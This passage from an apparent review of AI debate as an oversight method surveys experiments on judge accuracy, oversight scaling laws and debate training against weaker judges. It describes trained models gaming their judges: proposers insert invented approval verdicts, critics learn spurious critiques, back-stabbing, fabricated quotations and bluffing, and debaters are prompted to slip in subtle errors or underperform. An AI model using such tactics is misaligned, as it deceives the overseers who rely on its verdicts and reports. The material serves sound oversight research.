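Every debater did better when it argued for the right answer. On extractive tasks, stronger debaters also made the judge more accurate. On closed tasks, the debaters' ratings were closer together and the judge's accuracy varied little between them. The researchers think this is because a judge without the text depends on what the debaters tell it, whereas a judge who can see the whole question can partly ignore them. They describe the overall link between debater strength and judge accuracy as weaker than Khan and colleagues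 found, and doubt that the QuALITY result carries over robustly to other tasks.

A 2024 replication limited to mathematics had the same result. It used 100 GSM8K problems, each with a generated wrong answer and bogus proof, and tested seven debaters and four judges in one-speech debates. Debate was only slightly better than consultancy and did not consistently beat the unaided judge. Judge accuracy did not rise with the debaters' persuasiveness.

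The debaters' odd rankings make this null result hard to interpret. GPT-4o, one of the strongest models in the set, ranked last with two judges and no higher than fifth of seven with any judge, including itself. GPT-3.5-Turbo ranked first with two judges. There was some evidence that judges favor models similar to themselves. If the ratings mostly reflect stylistic preference, they can't show what happens as debaters become more capable. They do show that winning these judges' approval depended little on mathematical ability, which is a problem for a method that trains models on that approval.

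Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) returned to the same problems with a different measure in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (also circulated as *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols*). They argue that judge accuracy is the wrong measure to compare, since a judge can score well just by deferring to a good model. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet was free to choose its answer, it picked the right one on over 90% of a GSM8K sample.

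Their own measure is the extra reward for arguing the true answer:

agent score difference = log p⊤ − log p⊥.

Here p⊤ is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after the agent has argued for it, and p⊥ is the probability that it gives the false answer after the agent has argued for that instead. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logs is about 0.29. This judge tends to accept whichever answer the agent argues for, so it scores only 50% in consultancy, yet the agent still gets a higher score by being honest. When two copies of a model speak simultaneously in a debate, the judge reads the same transcript whichever debater is being scored, so p⊥ = 1 − p⊤ and the measure agrees with ordinary judge accuracy.

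The trial used 100 GSM8K problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Some of the agents had a calculator, but the judge did not. Debate gave honesty a larger advantage than any other protocol did. Consultancy did worse than both letting the judge answer unaided and showing it a single argument with no conversation, which suggests that questioning the consultant made this judge easier to manipulate.

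Stronger debaters also had a larger advantage from honesty, unlike in the earlier mathematics replication. This may partly result from how strength and that advantage were measured. Sudhir and colleagues define an agent's strength as its expected score, given how likely it is to argue for each answer. If the agent mostly argues for whichever answer is likely to score higher, as they recommend assuming, then in simultaneous debate between copies, its expected score and its advantage from honesty both depend on p⊤, and they automatically rise together once p⊤ is above one half. Measuring strength independently, for example by the model's own accuracy on the problems, would be a fairer test.

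### How wide a gap the judge can bridge

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) used many more models to study how oversight fails as the overseer falls further behind the system it oversees. They took ratings of general ability from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. They then rated how well each model played each role, overseer and overseen, in four games. One game was debate, where the overseer is the judge and wins by picking the right answer. In the others, models tried to find a hidden killer in a party game, looked for backdoors in code, or tried to stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story.

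They used lines fitted to these ratings to estimate how often oversight would succeed against a system rated 400 points higher, a gap at which voters would prefer the stronger model's answer about 91% of the time. They also allowed oversight in stages, where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every stage has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply, and two stages that each work 75% of the time succeed together only 56% of the time. With the best number of stages, the estimated success rates were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for the party game, 10.0% for code and 9.4% for the escape story. In every game, success generally fell as the gap grew.

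Debate's figure is by far the highest of the four, but a judge who flips a coin gets 50%, so by this estimate debate adds almost nothing at a 400-point gap. The estimate is extrapolated from prompted models on TruthfulQA, and the 400 points come from a popularity vote, so the exact size of the gap shouldn't be given much weight.

Engels and colleagues draw a more hopeful conclusion from how performance changed with general ability. Judges improved as general ability rose, while debaters' success at misleading them stayed about the same. Results were similar on QuALITY and PrOntoQA, but on BoolQ neither changed much. They take these results as a sign that a specialised judge might hold up against extremely persuasive debaters.

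But in these games one model supplied both debaters, so any gain in persuasiveness went to the honest side as well. A flat line means that the two sides' gains roughly cancelled. That is better than judges becoming easier to fool, but the hopes for debate depend on accuracy rising. The improvement in judges is also ambiguous, since a more capable model knows more of the answers before the debate starts. Nobody had optimized either debater against the judge, and Engels and colleagues list the reliance on prompted deception among their limitations.

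### What training the judge changes

Kenton and colleagues suggested that, with some practice at judging, a judge might answer better than it would unaided. Another team tried this in 2024 with MMLU-Pro, which has roughly high-school-level questions in mathematics, law, chemistry and other subjects. Each question has ten options, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the most plausible wrong one for the dishonest debater to defend. The debaters were GPT-4o, and the judges were the weaker GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini.

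The team fine-tuned each judge on debates with known answers. As a control, they fine-tuned a second copy on the same questions without the debates, because training on exam questions alone could teach a model the subject or what right answers look like. The judges that read the debates were about six percentage points more accurate than the controls.

An untrained GPT-3.5 judge, by contrast, did worse than the control that had seen no debate, whichever model was debating. So the arguments contained something useful that the judge could use only after training. That training plausibly taught it how far to trust an argument it only half understood, and which features tend to go with the honest side. Fine-tuning on a few hundred debates is unlikely to have made it much better at chemistry.

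The second possibility is worrying because some of those features may be habits particular to these dishonest debaters. GPT-4o was trained to be honest but not to debate, so it may have revealed when it was defending a wrong answer, much as GPT-4 did with the New York University judges. Training a debater to win would reward it for dropping such habits. The experiment also had no consultancy judge with the same practice, and in the pixel game that sort of practice removed most of debate's lead.

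Accuracy rose with debater strength under the trained judge, as on QuALITY. A reader pointed out that the judge had been trained on debates by GPT-4o, so it might have done worse with weaker debaters because their speeches were unfamiliar. One of the researchers replied that the debaters kept roughly the same ratings under an untrained judge, and that training a separate judge for each debater would give roughly the same graph. Results were mixed when the judge and debaters were the same model, and so equally able. GPT-4o mini gained from debate, GPT-3.5 did not, and the result for GPT-4o was not significant.

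### A critic that may agree

By 2026 much stronger models were available, and Elasky and colleagues tested five pairings of a stronger debater model with a weaker judge, on tasks where the judge could see everything the debaters saw. A proposer writes a solution, then a critic decides whether it is right and explains why. After some rebuttals, the judge rules on whether the solution is correct. In the consultancy baseline, the proposer defends its solution without a critic.

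Judges were scored by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "correct" and "incorrect" verdicts. The F1 score for "correct", for instance, combines the share of "correct" verdicts that were right with the share of correct solutions that received that verdict. Macro-F1 penalises a judge who approves everything. If 60.8% of the solutions are correct, such a judge has an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of only 0.378.

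In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, debate beat consultancy on code and logic puzzles in three of the five pairings, by 14 to 16 points. One of those leads shrank to about 7 points when the judge had a simpler prompt. The updated version, which added competition mathematics in June 2026, reports gains in five of eight combinations of models and task.

| Task | Debaters / judge | Debate | Consultancy | Solution alone |
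|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.906 | 0.766 | 0.719 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.773 | 0.615 | 0.621 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.833 | 0.692 | 0.661 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.791 | 0.777 | 0.789 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.739 | 0.741 | 0.729 |
| Math | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.690 | 0.535 | 0.641 |
| Math | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.746 | 0.682 | 0.750 |
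| Math | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.575 | 0.541 | 0.625 |

The mathematics results are less impressive when compared with the last column, where the judge reads the proposer's solution and no further argument. On mathematics, the solution alone beat consultancy with all three judges, because consultants persuaded them to accept wrong solutions. Debate's lead for the larger Qwen pairing is about 15 points over consultancy but only 5 over the solution alone, and for gpt-oss the lead over the solution alone disappears. On logic and on code with the larger Qwen models, debate still leads the solution alone by 15 to 19 points. These are the best results so far for debate across an ability gap.

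Elasky and colleagues use two conditions to explain the pattern in the original five pairings. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check what the critic says. In the three successful pairings, the judge worked through the problem itself in at least 78% of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed. In the other two, the judge checked much less often when it had a critic. The gpt-oss judge, for example, checked in 67–82% of cases without a critic but in only 16–31% with one, and in the rest of those it summarised what the critic had said. Models found checking easier than solving in every pairing, so that alone isn't enough for a pairing to succeed.

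The explanation is sensible, but with only five pairings it is still a hypothesis. Both conditions held in three pairings and neither held in the other two, so we can't tell from the data which of them matters, or whether both just come with more capable models. The judge and critic also always came from the same model family, so they may share blind spots.

One reader, who had worked on earlier debate experiments, objected that this was not adversarial debate and "sounds like a scaffolded grader". A critic that is free to agree has no incentive to mislead, and it gives a second opinion that is better informed than the judge's. The reader wanted the adversarial case tested because that is the case that matters for overseeing untrustworthy systems.

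The reader also doubted the scoring. Macro-F1 favors judges whose verdicts are balanced, even if they are guessing. When half the solutions are correct, a judge who randomly approves half of them scores 0.50, while one who randomly approves 90% scores about 0.40. Consultancy makes judges approve more, so it could score lower on this measure even if judges were no worse at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones.

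The team conceded that their debate was collaborative and answered the second point with new calculations. For the larger Qwen models on code, random judges with the same approval rates would differ by about one point, whereas the measured gap was 14. The five gains also remained when measured by Youden's J, t − f, which is zero for any judge who guesses. The gains in plain accuracy were smaller, at about 11 points on logic, 8 on code, and 2.5 and 5 on mathematics.

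The team plans to train its adversaries on both the zero-sum game and a mixed one. In the mixed game, the proposer and critic compete for reward when they disagree and usually get nothing when they agree, but both lose if they agree on a wrong answer. This penalty is meant to stop them from colluding, but it can be applied only if someone notices that the answer is wrong, and the judge may not be able to do so on the questions that matter most.

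These critics were trying to be right, but the published figures give some idea of what a critic that had learned to attack correct solutions could do with the same judges. The larger Qwen judge's recall, roughly the share of cases it classified correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. The gpt-oss judge fell from 0.903 to 0.564, and the smallest judge from 0.775 to 0.522. Some of the drop must come from the questions, since those the critic gets wrong are harder for everyone. Still, Elasky and colleagues think the judges were probably "just rubber stamping" the critic much of the time, despite instructions to check for themselves.

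## Training a proposer and a critic against a weaker judge

The preference training in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* made debaters better advocates, but it couldn't change which answers they defended, because the experimenters assigned those answers. In two experiments from 2026, training can also change the answer. Both use the proposer-critic game on mathematics problems, with a weaker judge. One model plays both roles and is trained by reinforcement learning to earn more reward. The proposer can win by arguing better, by fooling the judge, or by getting the problem right.

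A team in MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers, ran one of the experiments with open-weight models. Kenton and colleagues ran the other at Google DeepMind and reported it in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback) is RLHF with a language model in place of the human raters. Reward hacking means collecting reward without doing what the designers wanted. In RLAIF, it is mostly judge hacking.

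The players in both experiments debate a single solution. The MATS team found it harder to get real disagreement when each debater wrote its own. The two debaters often wrote essentially the same solution, then either agreed or argued about details that didn't matter.

### From votes to rewards

In the DeepMind experiment, the judge votes on each debate eight times independently. The proposer's reward r is the share of votes that accept its solution, and the critic's reward is 1 − r. If six of the eight votes accept, the proposer receives 6/8 = 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25.

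Each player learns from how its rewards compare across debates on the same question. The MATS team ran eight debates on each question and subtracted the proposer's average reward from its reward in each debate. If the proposer earned 0.75 in four debates and 0.25 in the other four, the average is 0.5. The solutions that earned 0.75 score +0.25 and become more likely, while the others score −0.25 and become less likely. The team scored the critic's speeches the same way, using the critic's rewards.

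Because of the subtraction, the proposer learns only from differences between solutions. A critic that lowered the judge's rating of every solution by the same amount would reduce the proposer's reward without changing what it learns.

Kenton and colleagues vary one turn at a time. To train the critic, they hold a solution fixed, sample several critiques of it and have the judge score each resulting debate. This way, a critic isn't rewarded just because the solution it faced was bad. Neither experiment updates the judge, and the reward in the debate runs never depends on the correct answers.

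### Measuring the proposer instead of the judge

When debaters are assigned sides, their answers can't improve, so judge accuracy is the natural measure. The new experiments also measure proposer accuracy, as Arcadia Alignment did, because a developer would keep only the proposer's first response after training.

Proposer accuracy and judge accuracy can move in opposite directions. Suppose a proposer is right 85% of the time, and t and f are again the probabilities that the judge accepts a right and a wrong solution. At first t = 0.95 and f = 0.30, so judge accuracy is 91%. Then the critic learns to make the judge reject most solutions, and t falls to 0.30 and f to 0.05. Judge accuracy drops to about 40%. But a right solution still earns 0.25 more reward than a wrong one on average, so training still favors right solutions, though less strongly than when the difference was 0.65.

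Elasky and colleagues point out that approving a wrong answer teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. But if the judge rejects everything, all solutions earn the same reward and the proposer learns nothing.

Proposer accuracy can be calculated only where somebody knows the answers. In these experiments it covers only the final answer, so a correct answer counts as a success even if the proposer guessed it or derived it incorrectly. It also doesn't measure honesty. The MATS team would have preferred to measure truthfulness but found it harder to define precisely.

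### A critic that learned to condemn correct work

The MATS team trained Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters, on the harder questions in MATH, a collection of competition problems. The judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. They compared four kinds of training:

- The proposer writes a solution and earns reward if it matches the answer key. The team expected this to be the ceiling.
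- The proposer writes a solution and the judge rewards it with no critic present. The team called this consultancy, although the proposer argues for its own answer and not for one chosen by a coin flip. They expected it to be the floor.
- The critic replies once to the solution before the judge decides.
- The critic replies, the proposer rebuts, and the critic speaks again.

Accuracy on new questions rose in all four conditions. With the Llama judge, both kinds of debate finished between the floor and the ceiling, as the team had hoped. When the judge was the same Qwen model as the debaters, the four results were hard to tell apart. That judge could classify solutions almost perfectly at the start, so a critic had little to add.

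In the four-turn debates with the Llama judge, agreement between verdicts and the truth fell sharply after the first 50 training steps, mainly because the judge rejected more correct solutions. The Qwen judge's verdicts worsened in the same way, but more slowly.

The transcripts showed that this happened because the critic had learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotive language, repeating that it was incomplete or fell short of a proof. In the four-turn version, it also learned to write at first that the proposal appeared correct, then declare it incorrect in the last speech, when the proposer could no longer reply. The team called these strategies the spurious critique and the back-stab.

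The team attributes both to the rules of the game. The critic gains whenever the judge rejects the solution, has no incentive to be honest, and speaks last. They suggest penalizing the critic when the proposer can show that a critique is spurious, or having both players write their final statements simultaneously. They don't yet know whether these changes would make the game sound or just uncover subtler tricks.

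This training applied considerably more optimization pressure than earlier debate training. Each step used eight debates on each of 64 questions, so a run of 100 steps contained 51,200 debates and cost about $250. In the four-turn version, the critic spoke twice per debate, so a habit that initially appeared in one of every 10,000 of its speeches would appear about ten times in a run, even if training never made it more common.

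The team regards the rise in proposer accuracy as only preliminary evidence that the training works. The plotted results come from a single random seed. The researchers were hoping for a positive result and had worked harder on the prompts for debate than on those for consultancy. They included a note about truth-seeking in the debaters' prompts and did not test what happens without it. They also did not compare the trained critic with one that stays fixed while the proposer learns, which would show whether training the critic helps.

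### The DeepMind comparison

Kenton and colleagues trained a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash and used the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The problems resembled those on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. The judge solved 66.7% of the held-out problems on its own. The model in training began slightly below that score and soon passed it, so the setup imitates a developer using last year's model to supervise this year's.

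The basic debate had one critique, and a longer version added a rebuttal by the proposer. Some comparison runs removed the critic, and others replaced the judge with an answer key to estimate the best result training could achieve.

To track the judge's quality, the researchers used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how closely yes-or-no verdicts follow the truth. It is 1 for a perfect judge and about 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. With a as the share of solutions that are correct and q as the share that the judge accepts, it can be written as

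MCC = (t − f)·√(a(1 − a) / (q(1 − q))).

Accuracy can understate how much a judge worsens when the proposer learns to sound more convincing. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 63 of those and 6 of the 30 wrong ones. Its accuracy is 87% and its MCC is 0.69. After the proposer becomes more convincing, the judge might accept 68 correct solutions and 24 wrong ones. Its accuracy would fall to 74% and its MCC to 0.29.

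Without a critic, the judge's MCC fell steadily during training. The proposer's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then declined. With a critic, the MCC held up for much longer, and accuracy levelled off without falling.

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, with critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Kenton and colleagues summarise this as the share of the gap to the answer key that debate recovered:

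(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%.

This percentage is fragile because the denominator is less than five points and the ceiling comes from a single training run. A ceiling one point higher would make it 37%, and one point lower would make it 57%. The baseline pools three runs, and the debate figure pools four with different word limits and prompts. The researchers estimate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because their calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

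The baseline's decline after its peak probably matters more than the two-point difference. The table reports the baseline's score at its peak, which a developer could find only with an answer key. On a task without one, the developer would see the reward still rising and keep training while the model got worse. Debate didn't require anyone to know when to stop, though it was slower to reach its peak, partly because only half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions and the researchers had cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable.

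### What the proposer learned without an opponent

The unopposed proposer learned to include a verdict in its solutions, in comments written as if by the judge or by an imaginary critic who had looked for errors and found none. About 90% of solutions had such comments by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The proposer also relied on shortcuts, adopted an authoritative tone and sometimes declared that the problem was flawed. Over the same period, the judge's written evaluations fell from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

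In one published example, a boss puts nine letters on a secretary's pile in order during the day, and the secretary always types the top one. Someone learns at lunchtime that letter 8 has been typed, and the question is how many orders are possible for typing the remaining letters. The proposer noticed that any subset of letters 1 to 7 might still be on the pile and answered 2⁷ = 128. But letter 9 may already have been typed, or may arrive at any point during the afternoon, so the correct answer is 704. After its answer, the proposer added many invented statements of approval, including "Bob can't find flaws" (Bob was the critic's name in the prompts, though no critic took part). The judge accepted the solution but misdescribed it, putting letter 9 last where the proposer had put it first.

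A different group found the same failure on easier problems. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), researchers trained a four-billion-parameter model on GSM8K with a copy of the model as its judge and no opponent. The judge's approval rate rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. The difference between t and f fell from 0.31 to 0.06, so the judge could barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's approval, the approval rate barely changed and accuracy rose by about three points. The tricks also worked on other judges. After one round of training, judges from three model families all accepted the model's answers to 255 questions on which at least one of them had rejected its earlier answer. On 117 of those questions, all of them had rejected it.

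Kenton and colleagues suggest that hacking spreads readily because a judge's weakness may be much the same on every question, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. When they trained on only a fifth of their problems, the performance of the model that learned from the answer key fell sharply on new problems, while that of the model that learned from the judge fell less. If this explanation is right, a small number of exploitable questions could teach a model a habit that works on the rest.

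Some ways of helping the judge failed to prevent hacking. Showing it two solutions and asking which was better led to faster hacking than showing it one. Making the proposer write in short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy and still ended in hacking.

### What the critic learned

With a critic present, the proposer did not include the imaginary verdicts in its solutions late in training, but it still took shortcuts. The critic often pointed out steps that the proposer had skipped or failed to justify. It also quibbled about the wording of problems, for instance whether a number had to be real. These quibbles sometimes won it a few of the eight votes but seldom a majority.

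In one debate, the critic worked as intended. The problem was to find the smallest value of an expression in three positive numbers. The proposer found a lower limit for one quantity, assumed the quantity could reach it, and got an answer of about 15.86. In fewer than 100 words, the critic explained that at this limit a cubic equation has only one real root where the solution needs three, so the quantity can't reach it. The judge checked the claim, agreed and rejected the solution. The true minimum is about 15.97, but the judge never found that value. It concluded that the answer was wrong because a step was faulty, and a solution with a faulty step can still reach the right answer.

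The critic was rewarded only for rejections, and it had two versions of its instructions. One told it to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions, and the other told it to present the strongest evidence against the solution. Early in training the critic often conceded, but by the end it rarely did, and it behaved the same under both versions.

Kenton and colleagues also tested whether the critic could learn to lead the judge to the truth. They kept the proposer fixed and used known answers to reward the critic whenever the judge reached the right verdict, whether the critic had to attack the solution or defend it. The critic improved only slowly. When they rewarded a critic just for classifying solutions as correct or incorrect, it learned to do so reasonably well, so the difficulty lay in convincing the judge. The researchers suggest that the judge may be too inconsistent for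 the critic to learn from, or too hard to persuade. Either explanation is troubling for debate, which relies on the truth being easier to defend.

Results conflict on whether the critic needs training. In DeepMind's preliminary runs, debates with a fixed critic did no better than runs without a critic, and Kenton and colleagues concluded that the critic has to be trained alongside the proposer. Arcadia Alignment, by contrast, found no significant gain from optimizing the critic with best-of-N. One possible reason for the difference is that a proposer in training can reuse a trick across questions, and so can learn what a fixed critic always misses.

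Even in the DeepMind runs, the critic seems to have stopped improving early. The researchers played saved versions of each player against slightly earlier and later versions of the other. The critic clearly improved for roughly the first quarter of training and the proposer for about the first 40%, but neither improved consistently after that. For most of training, the runs therefore tested the judge against a moderately trained critic that was not getting steadily stronger.

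### Handicapping the judge

To widen the ability gap, Kenton and colleagues disabled the judge's hidden reasoning and limited its written response to fewer than fifty words. The judge could then hardly solve the problems itself and had to rely more on what the players told it.

With no critic, the proposer hacked the handicapped judge very quickly. A critique slowed the decline in accuracy, and a critique followed by a rebuttal slowed it further. With the rebuttal, training against the handicapped judge produced nearly the same proposer accuracy as training against the ordinary judge with only a critique. Adding a rebuttal had shown no advantage for the ordinary judge in preliminary runs. These results support the idea that longer debates help weaker judges, an effect that had not appeared in the inference-only experiments.

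The critic mostly bluffed when it faced the handicapped judge. It invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem, and it emphasised these claims with bold type and capitals. Its valid objections were almost always about copying mistakes. The proposer used capitals and accusations of its own in its rebuttals. The judge's decisions nevertheless improved, and it paid more attention to the mathematics when it had the rebuttal.

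The quotation-checking software used in the QuALITY experiments would have caught these invented quotations. The judge could have checked them against the solution, but it had so little room to reason that it often accepted them without checking.

### Players told to mislead

Kenton and colleagues also prompted the players to be dishonest. In one version, they instructed the proposer to solve the problem in its hidden reasoning, insert a single subtle error, and present the resulting wrong answer as genuine.

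At first, the proposer followed the instruction to give wrong answers, usually badly. It jumped to answers that its own working didn't support, and in one solution it wrote, "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". As training went on, it stopped following the instruction and solved the problems instead. Its peak accuracy was close to that of a proposer with the ordinary prompt.

The proposer probably abandoned its instructions because it was rewarded only for the judge's approval, and a correct solution was the easiest way to get it. The proposer trained without a critic abandoned its instructions too, so the change was mostly due to the reward, and debate explains only a small part of it. As in the main experiment, the critic kept the judge reliable for longer and led to a somewhat higher peak.

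Dishonest instructions to the critic had a longer-lasting effect. In experiments with the handicapped judge, the researchers told the critic to defend wrong solutions and attack correct ones. It kept inventing arithmetic errors throughout training, and the judge often believed it. This makes sense because the instruction to attack correct solutions was consistent with the critic's reward, and training overrode dishonesty only where it lowered reward. The proposer's accuracy still rose about as much as it did with an ordinary critic.

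Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test. It is easier than the sixth condition because a model following a prompt has no goal of its own to protect. Overriding a prompt can be slow, however. When Brown, Kirch and colleagues told debaters to underperform only on health questions, the debaters' accuracy recovered much more slowly on those questions than on other subjects.

### The word limit

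The favorable DeepMind results depend on a word limit that the original proposal didn't mention in this form. Critiques and rebuttals could be no longer than 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and a player that exceeded the limit lost reward in proportion to the excess. The limit did not apply to the proposer's solution or to any hidden reasoning.

Without it, the critic gave longer and longer speeches and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favored long critiques. Kenton and colleagues report that the proposer's accuracy then collapsed, which is why they regard judge hacking as the probable default.

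A word limit works because it removes one known weakness of the judge. Khan and colleagues had similarly capped the length of arguments in their QuALITY tournament. But some errors take more than 150 words to explain to someone who can't see them unaided, and the critic can no longer expose those. This problem should get worse as solutions become harder and the judge falls further behind, which is when debate would be most useful. Even with the 150-word limit, the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated, although the proposer's accuracy stayed stable.

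### Why one critic corrupted its judge and the other didn't

Both experiments showed that a critic can raise the proposer's accuracy above what the judge achieves alone. Debate made the judge's verdicts worse in the MATS experiment but kept them from getting worse in the DeepMind experiment.

| | MATS | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Model in training | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Gemini 2.5 Flash class |
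| Weaker judge | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
| Problems | MATH, largely mastered at the start | Harder, with over a third unsolved at the start |
| Hidden reasoning | At most 768 tokens | No limit |
| Each critique | At most 768 tokens | At most 50, 100 or 150 words |
| Last speaker | Critic | Critic, or proposer when there was a rebuttal |

Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the problems. The Qwen model could already solve most of MATH and tell right solutions from wrong ones, which they think is why the MATS team had to weaken it by limiting its reasoning.

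Easy problems may encourage spurious critiques because they leave few real errors to find. If the proposer is right 95% of the time, an honest critic facing a perfect judge can win only 5% of its debates. Any further reward has to come from getting correct solutions rejected. If the proposer is right 65% of the time, finding real errors can win the critic 35% of its debates, so it is more worth learning. By the same reasoning, any debate training that succeeds would run into this problem, because as the proposer improves, more of the reward still available to the critic comes from misleading the judge.

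The MATS team blames the game's design, in which the critic gains from every rejection and has the last word. That can't be the whole explanation either, because DeepMind's critic had the same incentive and also spoke last in the basic version. In DeepMind's runs with rebuttals, the judge did better when the proposer spoke last, which fits the idea that the last word matters. But those debates were also longer, so the effect of speaking last is hard to separate from the effect of length.

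The length of the critiques may account for more of the difference than either explanation. A limit of 768 tokens allows roughly 550 to 600 words, about four times DeepMind's highest limit. When Kenton and colleagues removed their limit, they saw a critic dominate on hard problems, even with a capable model and full training. When they handicapped their judge, the bluffing became much worse. So harder problems alone didn't prevent judge hacking. Preventing it seems to require both a judge that can check what the critic writes and a limit on how much the critic can write. A run on DeepMind's problems with the MATS limits, or the reverse, would test this directly.

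### What a free choice of answer showed

The proposers in these experiments come closer to meeting the fifth condition, choosing a side, than any debater in the assigned-answer studies, because they had no assigned answer to defend and could change their answers during training.

This freedom led the MATS proposer toward the truth, even though its opponent was lying and the judge often believed the lies. That is a more hopeful result than one would expect with such a judge. But it comes from one seed, on problems the model had nearly mastered, where a correct solution was probably easy to find and a convincing wrong one may have been harder to write.

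In the DeepMind experiment, a proposer that could choose any answer eventually produced more wrong ones when it had no opponent, because the judge accepted them. This didn't happen when the proposer faced an opponent. Letting a model choose its answer is therefore not a safeguard by itself, and its choice depends on how well the rest of the game catches mistakes.

A critic that faces a correct solution earns no reward if the judge gets it right, so it has to mislead the judge or lose. In the 2018 game, by contrast, both debaters could give the same true answer and each would win half the time. Kenton and colleagues accept this difference. They compare the critic to a highly motivated defense attorney who argues the case whatever the facts, and say that the critic is still operating correctly when it lies, since nobody will use its speeches.

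The problem with that answer is that the critic and the proposer share one set of weights. Kenton and colleagues' main reason for debate training is to avoid emergent misalignment, in which a model rewarded for misbehavior in training starts to misbehave more generally. A critic that earns reward by inventing quotations is being rewarded for misbehavior, and the developer will deploy that same model as the proposer. The proposer's late solutions in the basic debates showed little sign of this, but both experiments covered only mathematics. Using separate weights for the two roles would reduce the risk but require twice the memory.

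Neither experiment can show whether a proposer ever knowingly gave a wrong answer. About a quarter of the DeepMind proposer's answers were still wrong at its peak, and final-answer accuracy doesn't distinguish honest mistakes from deliberate ones. Even the solution to the letter-typing problem, which included invented approval, reads as though the model believed the answer was 128. To find out, researchers would have to compare the answer a proposer submits to the judge with the one it gives when nothing depends on the judge's approval.

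## Human judges who start with false beliefs

A dishonest debater has an easier job when the judge already believes the falsehood, because it only has to give the judge reasons to keep that belief.

Suppose the arguments in a debate favor the truth three to one, so a judge who weighs them properly triples the odds of the right answer. A judge who starts undecided ends up 75% sure of the right answer. For a judge who starts 80% sure of the wrong answer, the debate raises the odds of the right one from 1 to 4 to 3 to 4, or 43%. That judge still picks the wrong answer, and the honest debater loses despite making the better case. Training a model on such verdicts would reward it for repeating a common mistake.

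The reading experiments couldn't show how false beliefs affect judges, because the judges had no opinions about the plot of a story they hadn't read. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their judges began with no strong view. Under these favorable conditions, human judges reached 84% accuracy with human debaters and 88% with the debaters Khan and colleagues had selected for persuasiveness.

Judges can also have beliefs about the AI system itself. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) asked 106 freelancers to check GPT-4's answers to questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants became more confident in the answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

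Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed the 2022 experiment in which Bowman and colleagues let people chat with an error-prone assistant. On the MMLU exam questions, people who exchanged more messages with the assistant were right less often. Many participants may have answered the questions they knew and trusted the assistant on the rest. That strategy can be more accurate than either the person or the assistant alone without anyone catching a mistake, and it stops being oversight once the assistant knows more than the person about everything. Recchia and colleagues did not test multi-round debates. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) study free-form debate in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*.

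### Contested claims about COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) screened 650 people for their views on COVID-19 and chose 68 as judges. Half held mainstream views and half were skeptical of the scientific consensus. The judges assessed 121 claims that experts had checked against journal articles. For each claim, a judge said whether it was true, spent three rounds with either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant, and then answered again. The judge could question the debaters or consultant, which had reference sources to cite.

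| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Skeptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Across 448 sessions of each kind, judges were ten points more accurate after debate than after consultancy (p < 0.01). The gap was 15.2 points among mainstream judges and 4.7 among skeptics, where it was not significant (p = 0.2). Rahman and colleagues conclude that debate helped mainstream judges most, but it raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups. The gap was larger among mainstream judges because consultants made them less accurate. This difference between the groups may be due to chance, since it was not significant in a model that allowed for repeated judgments by the same person (p = 0.13).

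Sorting people by their general views was also a poor way to find false beliefs. The skeptics began only 2 to 4 points less accurate than the mainstream judges. Someone who rightly believes that masks work could still misjudge one of the claims, that homemade cloth masks block viruses and bacteria less well than surgical masks. In the conference version of the paper, Rahman and colleagues added claims about climate change and reported that debate led consultancy by 4 to 10 points across the two topics.

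### Unfamiliar science

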